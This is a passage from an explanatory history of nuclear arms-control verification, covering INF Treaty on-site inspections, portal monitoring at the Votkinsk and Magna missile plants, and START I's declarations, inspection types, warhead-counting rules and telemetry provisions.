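| Baseline | Check the declared numbers | July and August 1988 | 16 hours before landing; site named after arrival | 10 |
| Elimination | Watch missiles and launchers being destroyed | July 1988 to May 1991 | 72 hours before landing, with the site named | 20 |
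| Close-out | Confirm that a base no longer has a role with banned missiles | Up to 60 days after the base closes | 16 hours before landing; site named after arrival | 10 |
| Short-notice | Recheck a declared site, open or closed | Until 31 May 2001, within a yearly quota | 16 hours before landing; site named after arrival | 10 |

When the INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, the Soviet Union handed over a list of 5,439 missiles, launchers and other items at 130 sites. The American list had 2,332 items at 31 sites. For each site, the lists gave map coordinates, a diagram of the boundary and the number of items inside. The first base the Americans chose to inspect from the Soviet list was Rechitsa, an SS-20 missile site in what is now Belarus.

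Their team landed in Moscow on 1 July, waited the required four hours and named the site. The Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get them there. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the team travelled by plane and bus, and the base commander briefed them for about an hour on where everything was. They began work at 4.01 in the morning. The treaty allowed 24 hours, but they finished in about eight and wrote a report in English and Russian, which both team leaders signed.

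The rules for such a visit are in the treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could guard the exits, stop any vehicle big enough to carry a banned item, and look inside any building or container large enough to hold one. If measurements from outside showed that a space was too small, they could not enter it. They could measure a missile but not open it. They brought tape measures, scales, torches and Polaroid cameras, and their hosts examined all of it on arrival. Only the escorts could take photographs, which they did when an inspector asked about something puzzling, and each side kept a print. If the question was still unresolved, either government could take it to the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's standing forum in Geneva.

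These restrictions limited inspectors to little more than what they needed to find a missile. They also made the declared measurements very important, because inspectors with tape measures needed reliable lengths to compare against. One American team therefore picked a missile of each Soviet type at random and measured it. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, recalled that the Soviets at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying it became unstable outside. Eventually they took one out and separated its two stages, and the Americans measured and weighed them with their own equipment.

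Moscow had to give 30 days' notice before the missile left Rechitsa, and it then had 25 days to complete the move. The SS-20s that the Soviet Union blew up went to Kapustin Yar, a test range near Volgograd. The Federation of American Scientists' *Elimination Schedules* explains that neither country could destroy anything unless the other's inspectors were there to watch. At the first of these inspections, the Soviets opened both ends of the canister so that the Americans could check that it held an SS-20.

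A demolition crew then blew up the missile. For the last two SS-20s, in May 1991, they crushed the front sections first. At another site, Sarny, soldiers cut up the launch vehicles. For the first six months, the treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them. The Soviet Union destroyed 72 SS-20s this way, while the United States launched none.

To close a missile base, the Soviet Union had to remove the missiles and their equipment, dismantle or destroy the missile shelters and launch pads, and stop all related activity. After American inspectors came to confirm this, the base could be used for something else. Lajoie mentioned one in Czechoslovakia that was reportedly going to become a sanatorium.

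The treaty also let each side return for short-notice inspections, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 altogether. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the host then had nine hours to get them there, which left little time to empty a missile base. The deadline was also hard on hosts with nothing to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections* puts the most distant site served from Moscow at nearly 1,200 kilometres away. Because of such distances, both countries kept aircraft ready for the inspectors.

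### One warhead or three

Short-notice inspections mattered most at former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25, the road-mobile intercontinental missile that the two governments had argued about under SALT II. The SS-25's range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the INF Treaty, but it travelled in a sealed canister that could have concealed an SS-20. The Americans worried that Moscow might keep a secret force of SS-20s disguised as SS-25s.

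The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, which pass through the wall of a missile's canister, so an inspector with a detector could check for the difference without opening it. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at two Soviet bases, one for each missile, and the Soviet escorts confirmed them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a missile then passed inspection if its canister's reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister and show what was inside.

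Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark reading for an SS-25 was 100. Readings from 50 to 150 would pass, while an SS-20 with three similar warheads would give about 300. Unlike SALT II's 5 percent rule, this loose margin was workable, because the readings for one warhead and three differ so much. The Americans also learned little from the detector about how the warhead was built.

The detector counted warheads but did not identify the missile, so an SS-20 carrying only one warhead might have passed. To address this, the treaty let inspectors choose one canister at random on each visit and have it opened, whatever the readings. If one of nine canisters at a base held a disguised SS-20, inspectors would have an 11 percent chance of finding it in one visit and about a 44 percent chance over five. Those odds are not very reassuring for a single missile, but a secret force would have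 needed many, which would have made inspectors more likely to find at least one.

### What the inspectors recorded

According to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections in 60 days, covering 129 Soviet sites. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections. One interpreter remembered long waits at airports, dusty bus journeys and hosts who went out of their way to show everything.

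By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed all 1,846 of its declared missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States all 846 of its own. The Federation of American Scientists counts 129 American teams that went to watch the Soviet eliminations. Both sides finished destroying their shorter-range missiles, those with ranges under 1,000 kilometres, a month before the November 1989 deadline. The negotiators also set an interim limit so that neither side would be far ahead during the destruction. By the treaty's 29th month, each could keep only enough deployed launchers for 171 warheads, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20s.

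Inspections ended on 31 May 2001. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. These totals almost certainly include changes of shift at the factory gates. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 459 American visits of the four kinds by June 1994, when the quotas left room for only 80 more, too few to reach 851. It lists 290 inspections at the Soviet factory separately. The two agencies must have counted differently in any case, because the 1994 list already has 554 inspections on the Soviet side, more than the final total of 540.

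In December 1988, after about 150 American inspections, Lajoie told a reporter in Riga that the treaty was being carried out "irreproachably". As a guest speaking to the Soviet press, he had reason to be polite, but the eliminations support his assessment, since inspectors from the other side watched them and the final numbers match the declarations.

### The sites that nobody declared

The inspectors could confirm that the declared missiles were gone, but they had no right to search for others. Lajoie reminded an American audience that the treaty did not create an "anyplace, anytime" system and that he could inspect only the sites on the Soviet list. He could not search an unlisted warehouse for an SS-20. Carlucci had admitted in 1987 that the US government did not know how many hidden missiles the Soviet Union might have.

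The negotiators closed part of this gap with satellites. Some SS-25 bases had never held SS-20s, so they were not on the list. During the first three years, the United States could ask up to six times a year to see such a base from above. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles and launchers into the open, where they had to stay for up to six hours. The Americans could time the request for clear weather and a satellite overhead.

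The treaty also left out missiles owned by other countries, because it bound only the two superpowers. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria had shorter-range missiles. Those countries or their successors scrapped them between 1991 and 2002, without inspections under the treaty.

Halsted, who had worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Carter, thought the whole inspection system was oversold. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, he argued that if satellites raised a suspicion and inspectors then found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. Inspections would reassure people mainly when they already believed that Moscow was complying. He put more trust in satellites and in the Soviets' lack of motive to cheat, since they could openly build SS-25s to hit every target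 that their SS-20s had covered.

Halsted was probably right about the motive, but he underrated the inspections in his first argument. They made the declared bases, depots and repair shops unusable for a secret force. Moscow would have had to build or find replacements, and each would have been another site that satellites might detect.

The main reply to the worry about hidden missiles also relied on NTM. A missile force needs launchers and trained crews, and commanders want test flights to confirm that old missiles still work. The treaty banned all of this, and test flights and field deployments are hard to hide from satellites and radars. Paul Nitze's "high confidence" in the treaty rested on this argument. The argument is weaker for a few dozen SS-20s hidden in a warehouse, because the type was already proven and the missiles could have gone without new tests for some years. But they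 would have added very little to the more than 10,000 long-range nuclear weapons that each side still had and the treaty did not cover.

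## Votkinsk and Magna: inspectors living at missile factory gates

A factory that kept making SS-20s would have been a bigger problem than a few dozen hidden in a warehouse, which could only age. The INF Treaty allowed the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, to keep assembling the SS-25. The two governments therefore agreed on portal monitoring. American inspectors would live outside the plant's gate for up to 13 years and check what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

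### A permitted missile much like the banned one

An SS-25 leaving the plant looked much like an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters of similar size and weight, and similar railcars. Inspectors could not tell them apart with the neutron detectors they used at missile bases, because missiles left the factory without warheads.

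The SS-20 and SS-25 differed most clearly above the first stage. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors therefore had to find a difference of 20 centimetres, or about 7 percent, in a missile inside a canister inside a railcar. Lajoie, the head of the American inspection agency, described the worry as a "missile inside of a missile", meaning an SS-20 in a sleeve that made it look like an SS-25. SALT II's 5 percent rule had set a similar margin, which was too fine to check from a distance but manageable from a few metres away.

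The first 24 Americans started work on 2 July 1988. The treaty allowed up to 30 at a time, and none of them could enter the plant. They watched the gate in shifts around the clock and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter. On patrol they could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it. Aircraft could not land inside except in an emergency. With the fence secure, the inspectors could concentrate on one railway line and one road.

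Most of the American inspectors at Votkinsk were civilians working for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, under a handful of military officers. Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse, wrote in a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists that they lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask permission a full day before leaving, and the Soviets often said no.

### One railcar's way out

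The treaty gave inspectors the right to weigh vehicles, but at Votkinsk they didn't use it. In December 1989 the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (Federation of American Scientists), which replaced weighing with a length test. Inspectors could look inside any railcar at least 14 metres long, even one too light to hold an SS-20.

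The Soviets had to announce a long railcar at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate and declare whether it held a missile as large and heavy as an SS-20. The inspectors cleared other vehicles from the area and let the car through at no more than 10 kilometres an hour, past infrared sensors that measured it. Shorter cars could go straight on. If the Soviets said that a long car held no missile, the inspectors looked inside, and the Soviets had to show that any large container held something else.

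If the Soviets declared a missile, the inspectors climbed into the railcar and measured the canister. The Soviets then closed the car and fixed markers to the outside to show where an X-ray beam should turn on and off. The Americans attached the car to a cable and pulled it past CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar. The scan covered 3.39 metres, made up of the missile's second stage and a short stretch at each end. At the prescribed speed of 15 centimetres a second, this took about 23 seconds. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed two paper copies of the image, and the car could leave.

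The agreement limited the inspectors' image to strips along the top and bottom edges of the missile, leaving out a band 139 centimetres wide through the middle. The strips showed where the straight sides of the second stage ended and the curved ends began, so inspectors could measure its length. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the missiles spanned about 28 pixels.

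The Soviets also attached radiation detectors to the railcar to check that the beam had stayed within bounds. If it had strayed, the Americans had to erase the image and start again. If the machine broke down and the Americans couldn't repair it within four hours, the car could leave without a scan. But if the Soviets had caused the fault, the car had to wait, so they couldn't get a missile out unscanned by sabotaging the machine.

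### Opening eight canisters a year

CargoScan was not in regular use until March 1990. Before that, inspectors measured each canister from the outside and relied on their treaty right to choose a canister eight times a year and have the Soviets remove its front cover.

Suppose that N canisters leave in a year and k of them hold a disguised SS-20. If inspectors open n canisters at random, their chance of catching at least one SS-20 is

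1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible choices that miss every disguised missile. With invented figures of 60 canisters, six disguised missiles and eight openings, there are about 2.56 billion ways to choose the eight canisters. About 1.04 billion of these, or 41 percent, miss all six SS-20s. The inspectors would therefore have about a 59 percent chance of catching at least one.

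The table holds the 60 canisters and eight openings fixed and varies the number of disguised missiles. The last column assumes the cheating continues at the same rate for three years.

| Disguised missiles a year | Chance of catching at least one in a year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 35% |
| 6 | 59% | 93% |
| 20 | 97% | More than 99.9% |

Opening eight canisters a year gave inspectors little chance of finding a single illegal missile. But to build a force of 60 in three years, Moscow would have had to ship 20 a year, and inspectors would almost certainly have detected the cheating.

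The formula slightly overstates the inspectors' chances of catching a disguised SS-20. It assumes that opening a canister always exposes one, but Lajoie said it was difficult to see past the third stage, and his agency was still negotiating over an instrument to measure the second. The Soviets could also count the openings. If the inspectors had used all eight by Christmas, the plant could have shipped disguised missiles without risking an opening until the next treaty year began in June, so the inspectors had good reason to save one.

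Scanning every car makes detection much more likely. A machine that never made a mistake would find even one disguised missile among 60. A machine that recognised only nine out of ten would still have a 90 percent chance of finding a single missile, compared with 13 percent from the openings. For six missiles, the chance of missing them all would be one in a million if each scan were independent. But a sleeve that hid one missile from the machine would probably hide the others too, so it was useful that the inspectors also kept the right to open eight canisters.

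Neither method could detect an SS-20 assembled elsewhere. Votkinsk assembled rocket motors, canisters and other parts from several factories, and Moscow could in principle have sent those parts to another building. Lajoie himself thought that the one place where 30 Americans lived might not be the most likely place for cheating. The monitors mainly kept Moscow from using an existing assembly line with experienced workers to build SS-20s.

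### The CargoScan dispute of March 1990

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviets disagreed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets raised concerns about X-ray safety, the joint operating procedures and storing data on magnetic tape. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at Votkinsk, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about how the X-rays would affect the SS-25's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal. These concerns were reasonable, since the SS-25 was one of the most modern Soviet missiles and the INF Treaty did not limit it.

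The Americans were under pressure too. Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents were using the machine's delay to argue that the treaty could not be verified. Washington had also just learned that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned for the two superpowers.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had it measured and then asked for a scan. The Soviets refused to move the railcar to the scanner. Both sides agreed to put it in the inspection building next to the gate, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. Two newspaper columnists claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. Lifflander recalls that the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone and eventually laid them on the floor, while the Americans threw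 a football around. The factory's staff asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay the $27,000 it owed so far in fines for late delivery.

On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving. Peterson protested that they were denying the United States its treaty rights and asked them to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors saw three stages, as expected in an SS-25. The car left without a scan, and two more missile cars followed after inspectors had examined them by hand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* reported instead that all three left on Saturday, 10 March.

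The military risk was small. Looking inside the first canister had largely settled what it held, and the other two missiles had received the same kind of check as most missiles since 1988. But if Moscow could decide when a machine was ready, it could put off any inspection that relied on new equipment. Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty until then.

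The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. George Look, the Defense Secretary's representative on the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin, a Soviet defence-industry official, led the Soviets. In five days they agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns. The Federation of American Scientists does not list the changes, but reports that CargoScan could still do everything the December agreement allowed. By the end of March the Americans were scanning the missile cars.

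The commission had done much of the preparation for this. It began meeting in June 1988, and the Federation of American Scientists lists portal monitoring among the major topics of the commission's first 18 months. Inspectors sent questions to their governments, which passed them to the commission, and the commission worked the answers into the December 1989 agreement. By March, written limits on the image already existed, and the experts had to decide whether one particular machine kept to them. Washington also helped by calling the incident an "ambiguity" instead of a violation, which let Moscow give way without admitting that it had broken the treaty.

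### Soviet inspectors in Utah

The United States assembled no missile that resembled a banned one, so it had no real equivalent of Votkinsk. It offered Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna for reciprocity. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 to 1987 and still made other motors. The Americans put a double fence around the part that had worked on the Pershing.

Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived with 21 other Soviet inspectors on 2 July 1988 but waited until 5 July to start, out of respect for the American holiday. His team worked 24-hour shifts, walked the two-mile fence at random times and watched every vehicle that left. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left in an average week. For more than a year the Soviets had no electronic equipment in operation and relied on their eyes, a tape measure and a fixed measuring rod.

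The Soviet inspectors at Magna were looking for anything big enough to be the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The December 1989 agreement lowered the length threshold to 3.25 metres. Vehicles that could carry something of that size had to use the main gate, where the inspectors could look inside. The Soviets installed no X-ray machine, because the Americans let them see and measure every rocket stage of that size. Trucks carrying nitroglycerin or other explosives could pass without stopping, but the Americans had to give 30 minutes' notice, and the inspectors could measure each type of truck once.

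Soviet inspectors had less to find at Magna than American inspectors had at Votkinsk, but their presence gave each government a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Magna to see it. The treaty also linked the monitoring rights at the two sites. Both sides would lose those rights if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one.

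### Votkinsk under START I

INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the successor to the On-Site Inspection Agency. The Russians left Magna, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk because START I had its own provisions for portal monitoring. Under START I they counted permitted missiles, whereas under the INF Treaty they had looked for a banned type. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that counting mobile missiles at the factory gave some assurance against breakout, because these missiles are designed to be hard to find once they leave. The monitors could also read the unique identifier, or serial number, on each mobile missile's canister.

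The last American inspectors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START I expired. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that Russia insisted on keeping factory monitoring out of the next treaty. Experts told AFP (2009) that Moscow saw the old rules as lopsided concessions by a weak Soviet Union. The monitoring was in fact lopsided by then, since Russia had no inspectors at American plants and the United States was not building new long-range missiles.

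In Washington, the two parties argued about who had given up the site. The Washington Times (2009) reported that some Republican members of Congress said nothing could replace a daily presence. A senior Republican Senate aide warned that Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles once the Americans had gone, and another Republican aide said that "you can't count mobile missiles from space." Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied that the United States could also use regular inspections, data exchanges and intelligence on test flights, and that how much it lost depended on what the new treaty put in place of the monitors.

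Paula DeSutter, who had handled verification under President George W. Bush, said the administration had not planned to limit missiles in the next agreement, so it saw no need to count every one Russia made. President Obama's negotiators did want to limit them, so she thought it would have made sense for them to keep inspectors at Votkinsk.

The cost of portal monitoring is hard to judge. The inspection agency expected to spend $82.9 million in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*, but that covered all its work. Monitoring a single gate was certainly expensive. Each side paid its own residents' living costs, and in January 1989 the US Air Force made ten cargo flights to supply Votkinsk. Inspectors also had less to monitor in later years. The Washington Times reported that Russia had built "dozens" of missiles in the 15 years of START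 I monitoring, which suggests only a few a year.

That low output also makes the warning about hundreds of new missiles look exaggerated, because Russia would have had to expand production greatly to build them. But the Republicans were right that satellites could not provide the same running count of mobile missiles, and for a treaty that limited missiles, that count was probably worth the cost of a small team. The harder problem was political, since the United States had no comparable factory to open in return. The next treaty, New START, had no portal monitoring. Instead, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, each side had to report within 48 hours when a treaty-limited item left a factory.

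## START I: declarations, twelve kinds of inspection and missile test data

The Americans who stayed at Votkinsk after 2001 were counting mobile missiles under START I, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev had signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The treaty cut the number of ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers but banned none of these outright. Mayhew and colleagues call its verification regime by far the most detailed to date. Its inspection protocol alone runs to 74 pages.

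The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, and the treaty did not take effect until December 1994. By then Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had taken over the Soviet obligations.

### Limits on weapons that stayed in service

Both sides had seven years to reach the final limits, with intermediate ceilings after three and five years. The limits in the table come from the US State Department's *START Treaty*. The 1990 figures come from the US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, in a copy from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

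| What counts | Final limit for each side | United States, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Deployed heavy ICBMs | 154 | 0 | 308 |
| Warheads under the counting rules | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| – on ICBMs and SLBMs | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| – on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| – on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | Below the limit | Below the limit |
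| Throw-weight, in metric tons | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

As in SALT II, the SS-19 set the upper limit for a light ICBM, so in practice only the Soviet SS-18, which carried ten warheads, counted as heavy. The Soviet Union promised to destroy at least 22 SS-18 launchers a year, enough to cut the total from 308 to 154 in seven years.

START I needed more checking than the INF Treaty because it capped weapons instead of banning them. Finding an SS-18 in a silo did not prove a violation, since Russia could keep 154 of them. Each government therefore needed an up-to-date record of the other's whole force, including the warheads on each missile, for as long as the treaty lasted.

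FAS points out that the treaty put no overall limit on spare SLBMs or spare missiles for silos, though it restricted where each side could keep them. These spares are of little use without a submarine or a silo, and those are easy to see. Spare mobile missiles need only a truck or a railcar, so the treaty capped them at 250.

### A running account of every missile

Each government declared its weapons, site by site, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, and updated the whole list every six months. Between updates it reported changes by notification. The American commentary lists just over a hundred kinds of notification in ten categories. Most went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently linked offices in the two capitals, and the receiving side had an hour to acknowledge each one. They also exchanged map coordinates and site diagrams, but kept these from the public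 at Soviet insistence.

Notifications made the other sources more useful. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, they were meant to help each side understand what its NTM detected and prepare for inspections.

When a new SS-25 left Votkinsk, the monitors at the gate saw it, and it counted under the treaty from then on. Russia reported the move and had 30 days to get the missile to another declared site. If a satellite photographed it on the way, American analysts could match the photograph to the report. When the missile arrived, the total for its new base went up by one, and visiting inspectors could check its serial number. To hide the missile, Russia would have had to get it past the monitors, leave it out of every later report and keep it away from any site that inspectors might visit.

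Under START I, a deployed launcher counted as holding a missile even when it was empty. A launch canister counted as full from the time it left the factory until the missile was fired or taken out for destruction. Without these rules, a government with too many launchers could have claimed that some were empty, and the other side could not have disproved this with satellites.

One gap remained because the treaty did not count canisters holding training models and let each side keep them anywhere, yet a satellite cannot distinguish a training canister from a real one. If the Americans spotted a canister at an undeclared site, they could only ask about it. The Russians would have been expected to show that it was harmless, perhaps by inviting a special visit.

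### Twelve inspections, five questions

The treaty created twelve types of inspection, in addition to the permanent monitoring at factories. The table groups them by the question each was meant to answer, using FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

| Question | Types of inspection | How many and when |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared numbers right? | Baseline data, data update, new facility, post-exercise dispersal | Baseline visits in the first months; then 15 data updates a year; new sites within 60 days of notification; up to 40 percent of the bases in a dispersal exercise |
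| Does a missile carry too many warheads? | Re-entry vehicle | 10 a year |
| Are scrapped weapons and closed sites really out of use? | Conversion or elimination, close-out, formerly declared facility | Close-outs within 60 days of notification; 3 visits a year to formerly declared sites |
| Is anyone secretly assembling mobile missiles? | Suspect-site | Within the 15 for data updates |
| Do the weapons match their descriptions? | Technical characteristics, distinguishability and baseline exhibitions | Around the start of the treaty, and later for new types |

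In a normal year, the quotas allowed each side 28 short-notice visits. Visits to new sites and after exercises came on top of that.

The exhibitions made the other inspections possible. Inspectors cannot identify a missile at a base unless they know what it should look like, so each side had to show the other every type of missile and mobile launcher and let inspectors confirm the declared measurements. The two governments agreed to hold these exhibitions within 240 days of signing, without waiting for the treaty to take effect.

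Inspectors could carry out "suspect-site inspections" only at factories on an agreed list, although the name sounds like a right to search anywhere. The list began with three factories in each country and could grow if other plants started making missiles as large as the mobile missiles. As under the INF Treaty, inspectors had no right to enter an undeclared building.

The governments also worried about spying. Each could list up to 400 inspectors and 300 resident monitors. A host could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but it could reject a proposed inspector only over a criminal charge, a conviction or an earlier expulsion. Monitors stayed longer and moved around more freely, so they had more chances to spy.

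### Warheads as a unit of account

A "warhead" in START I was what FAS calls a unit of account, not a physical object. The treaty attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile. Each side's total came from multiplying that number by its deployed missiles of each type and adding the results. SALT II had only distinguished missiles with MIRVs from those without.

For existing types, the two sides agreed on the numbers and wrote them into the treaty. For a new type, they used the largest number of re-entry vehicles that it had carried in a flight test. A country could have exploited this by testing a big missile with a single re-entry vehicle and adding more later, so the negotiators also set a minimum based on throw-weight:

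minimum warheads = 40 percent of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down

The American commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and re-entry vehicles of 100 kilograms each. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 440 kilograms, enough for four re-entry vehicles, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads even if it has only flown with one. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for re-entry vehicles, but the Soviets insisted on 40 percent because some of their designs were less efficient.

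The counting rules were much more generous for bombers. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20 of the missiles, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry 16. These rules applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, so up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons could go uncounted. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. Each side could therefore deploy well over the limit of 6,000 weapons.

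Each side could also "download" some missiles, which meant removing warheads so that each missile counted for fewer. The Soviet SS-N-18, an SLBM, is an example. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to count it as seven warheads. In late 1990 the Soviets said they had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the seven-warhead platforms, which are the mountings inside the missile's nose. The treaty therefore attributed three warheads to it.

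A submarine with 16 of these missiles had counted as 112 warheads (16 × 7) and now counted as 48 (16 × 3). The reduction of 64 counted against a Soviet downloading allowance of 1,250 warheads. An American inspector could pick one of the missiles and check that it carried no more than three re-entry vehicles. A fourth would be a violation, even though the missile had once carried seven.

Downloading made breakout easier, because the warheads could go back on. The negotiators limited this risk in several ways:

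- Neither side could raise a missile's number again.
- If a side took off more than two warheads per missile, it had to destroy the old platform and fit a new one. For the American Minuteman III it had to do this in every case.
- ICBMs of the same type with different numbers could not share a base, so inspectors always knew what number to expect there.
- The SS-18 had to stay at ten, so Moscow could meet the heavy-missile limits only by getting rid of launchers.

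These rules still let a side take one or two warheads off some other missiles and keep the old platforms, whose empty places could hold warheads again.

Even ten inspections a year could give a good chance of detecting large-scale cheating among hundreds of missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia has 400 SLBMs and secretly puts four extra warheads on 100 of them, gaining 400 warheads. If inspectors choose ten missiles at random, the formula from the Votkinsk example gives them about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one overloaded missile. The real odds were worse, because inspectors could make only two such visits a year to any one base and could not reach submarines at sea.

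Inspectors might also pick an overloaded missile and still not see everything it carried. The US State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* let the hosts prepare the front of the missile for viewing in the launcher, next to it, in a vehicle or at a special site. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, which later caused trouble.

### Mobile missiles

Missile trucks are harder to count than silos because they move, which they do so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them. If a satellite photographs ten silos in one place and ten in another, there are 20 silos, but if it photographs ten trucks in one forest on Monday and ten in another on Friday, there may be 20 trucks or only ten.

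The negotiators dealt with this by requiring road-mobile launchers to be based in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. The garages there could not have room for more launchers than the side had declared. The restricted areas sat within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England, where the launchers could train without notification. Moves to another base required notification and had to be finished within 25 days.

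Each side could ask the other up to seven times a year to display weapons for its satellites. For road-mobile missiles, the other side had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and move the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. The launchers had to stay there until 18 hours after the request. One request could cover up to a tenth of the other side's road-mobile launchers, all at a single base. A display could reveal that an area held too many launchers, but it was less useful for finding missing ones, because launchers that were out training did not have to return.

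Unique identifiers helped with this problem. Every missile for a mobile launcher carried a serial number applied by its owner. Inspectors could therefore notice if Russia showed them the same missile at two bases while keeping an undeclared one out of sight.

Missiles on trains could travel across the whole rail network, so the treaty controlled where they started from. Each side could have at most seven rail garrisons, each with no more than two exits. Trains carrying the same type of missile had to have the same arrangement of railcars, which made them easier to recognise. No more than half of the launchers could be out on routine movements at once.

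Spare missiles were also a danger because a crew that had fired one could load another. START I banned "rapid reload", as SALT II had, but this time the treaty defined it as reloading a silo in under 12 hours or a mobile launcher in under four. It also required most stores of spare mobile missiles to be at least 100 kilometres from launchers of the same type.

All these rules had an exception for a crisis. If a government feared an attack, it could declare an "operational dispersal" and send out its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers for as long as it liked. During that time it could stop most notifications and refuse inspections and displays. Once the dispersal ended, it had three days to resume notifications and four to readmit inspectors, and the other side got two extra displays.

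So either side could suspend much of the verification system just when the other would be most worried. Neither military would have agreed to reveal the positions of its mobile missiles in a crisis, because they deter an attack only if the enemy cannot find them. The exception was hard to use to cheat secretly, because a government had to announce the dispersal, which would itself have caused alarm, and the ban on interfering with NTM stayed in force throughout.

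The rules were stricter for exercises. Each side could hold up to two in any two calendar years, each lasting no more than 30 days, and inspectors could then visit some of the bases to check for extra launchers.

### What missile tests revealed

START I replaced SALT II's disputed rule on encrypted telemetry with a nearly complete ban. During every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM, the testing side had to broadcast all the measurements it made on board. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or keep the data in a capsule to recover later.

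After the test, the country that tested the missile also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast. The other side could compare these with its own recordings, which made it harder to leave anything out. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* shows that the United States and Russia supplied each other with machines to play the tapes.

FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that the testing side had to help the other side interpret its data tapes. It had to describe the format of the data and identify the channels that recorded acceleration, stage separation and the release of re-entry vehicles, but it did not have to explain the other channels. It also had to supply an acceleration profile for the whole missile, based on engineering estimates if it had no suitable measurements.

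Acceleration is so useful because it depends on mass. Leaving out gravity and air resistance, a stage with thrust F and total mass m accelerates at a = F/m. If analysts know the thrust and the mass of the stage itself, they can work out the payload:

payload = F/a − mass of the stage

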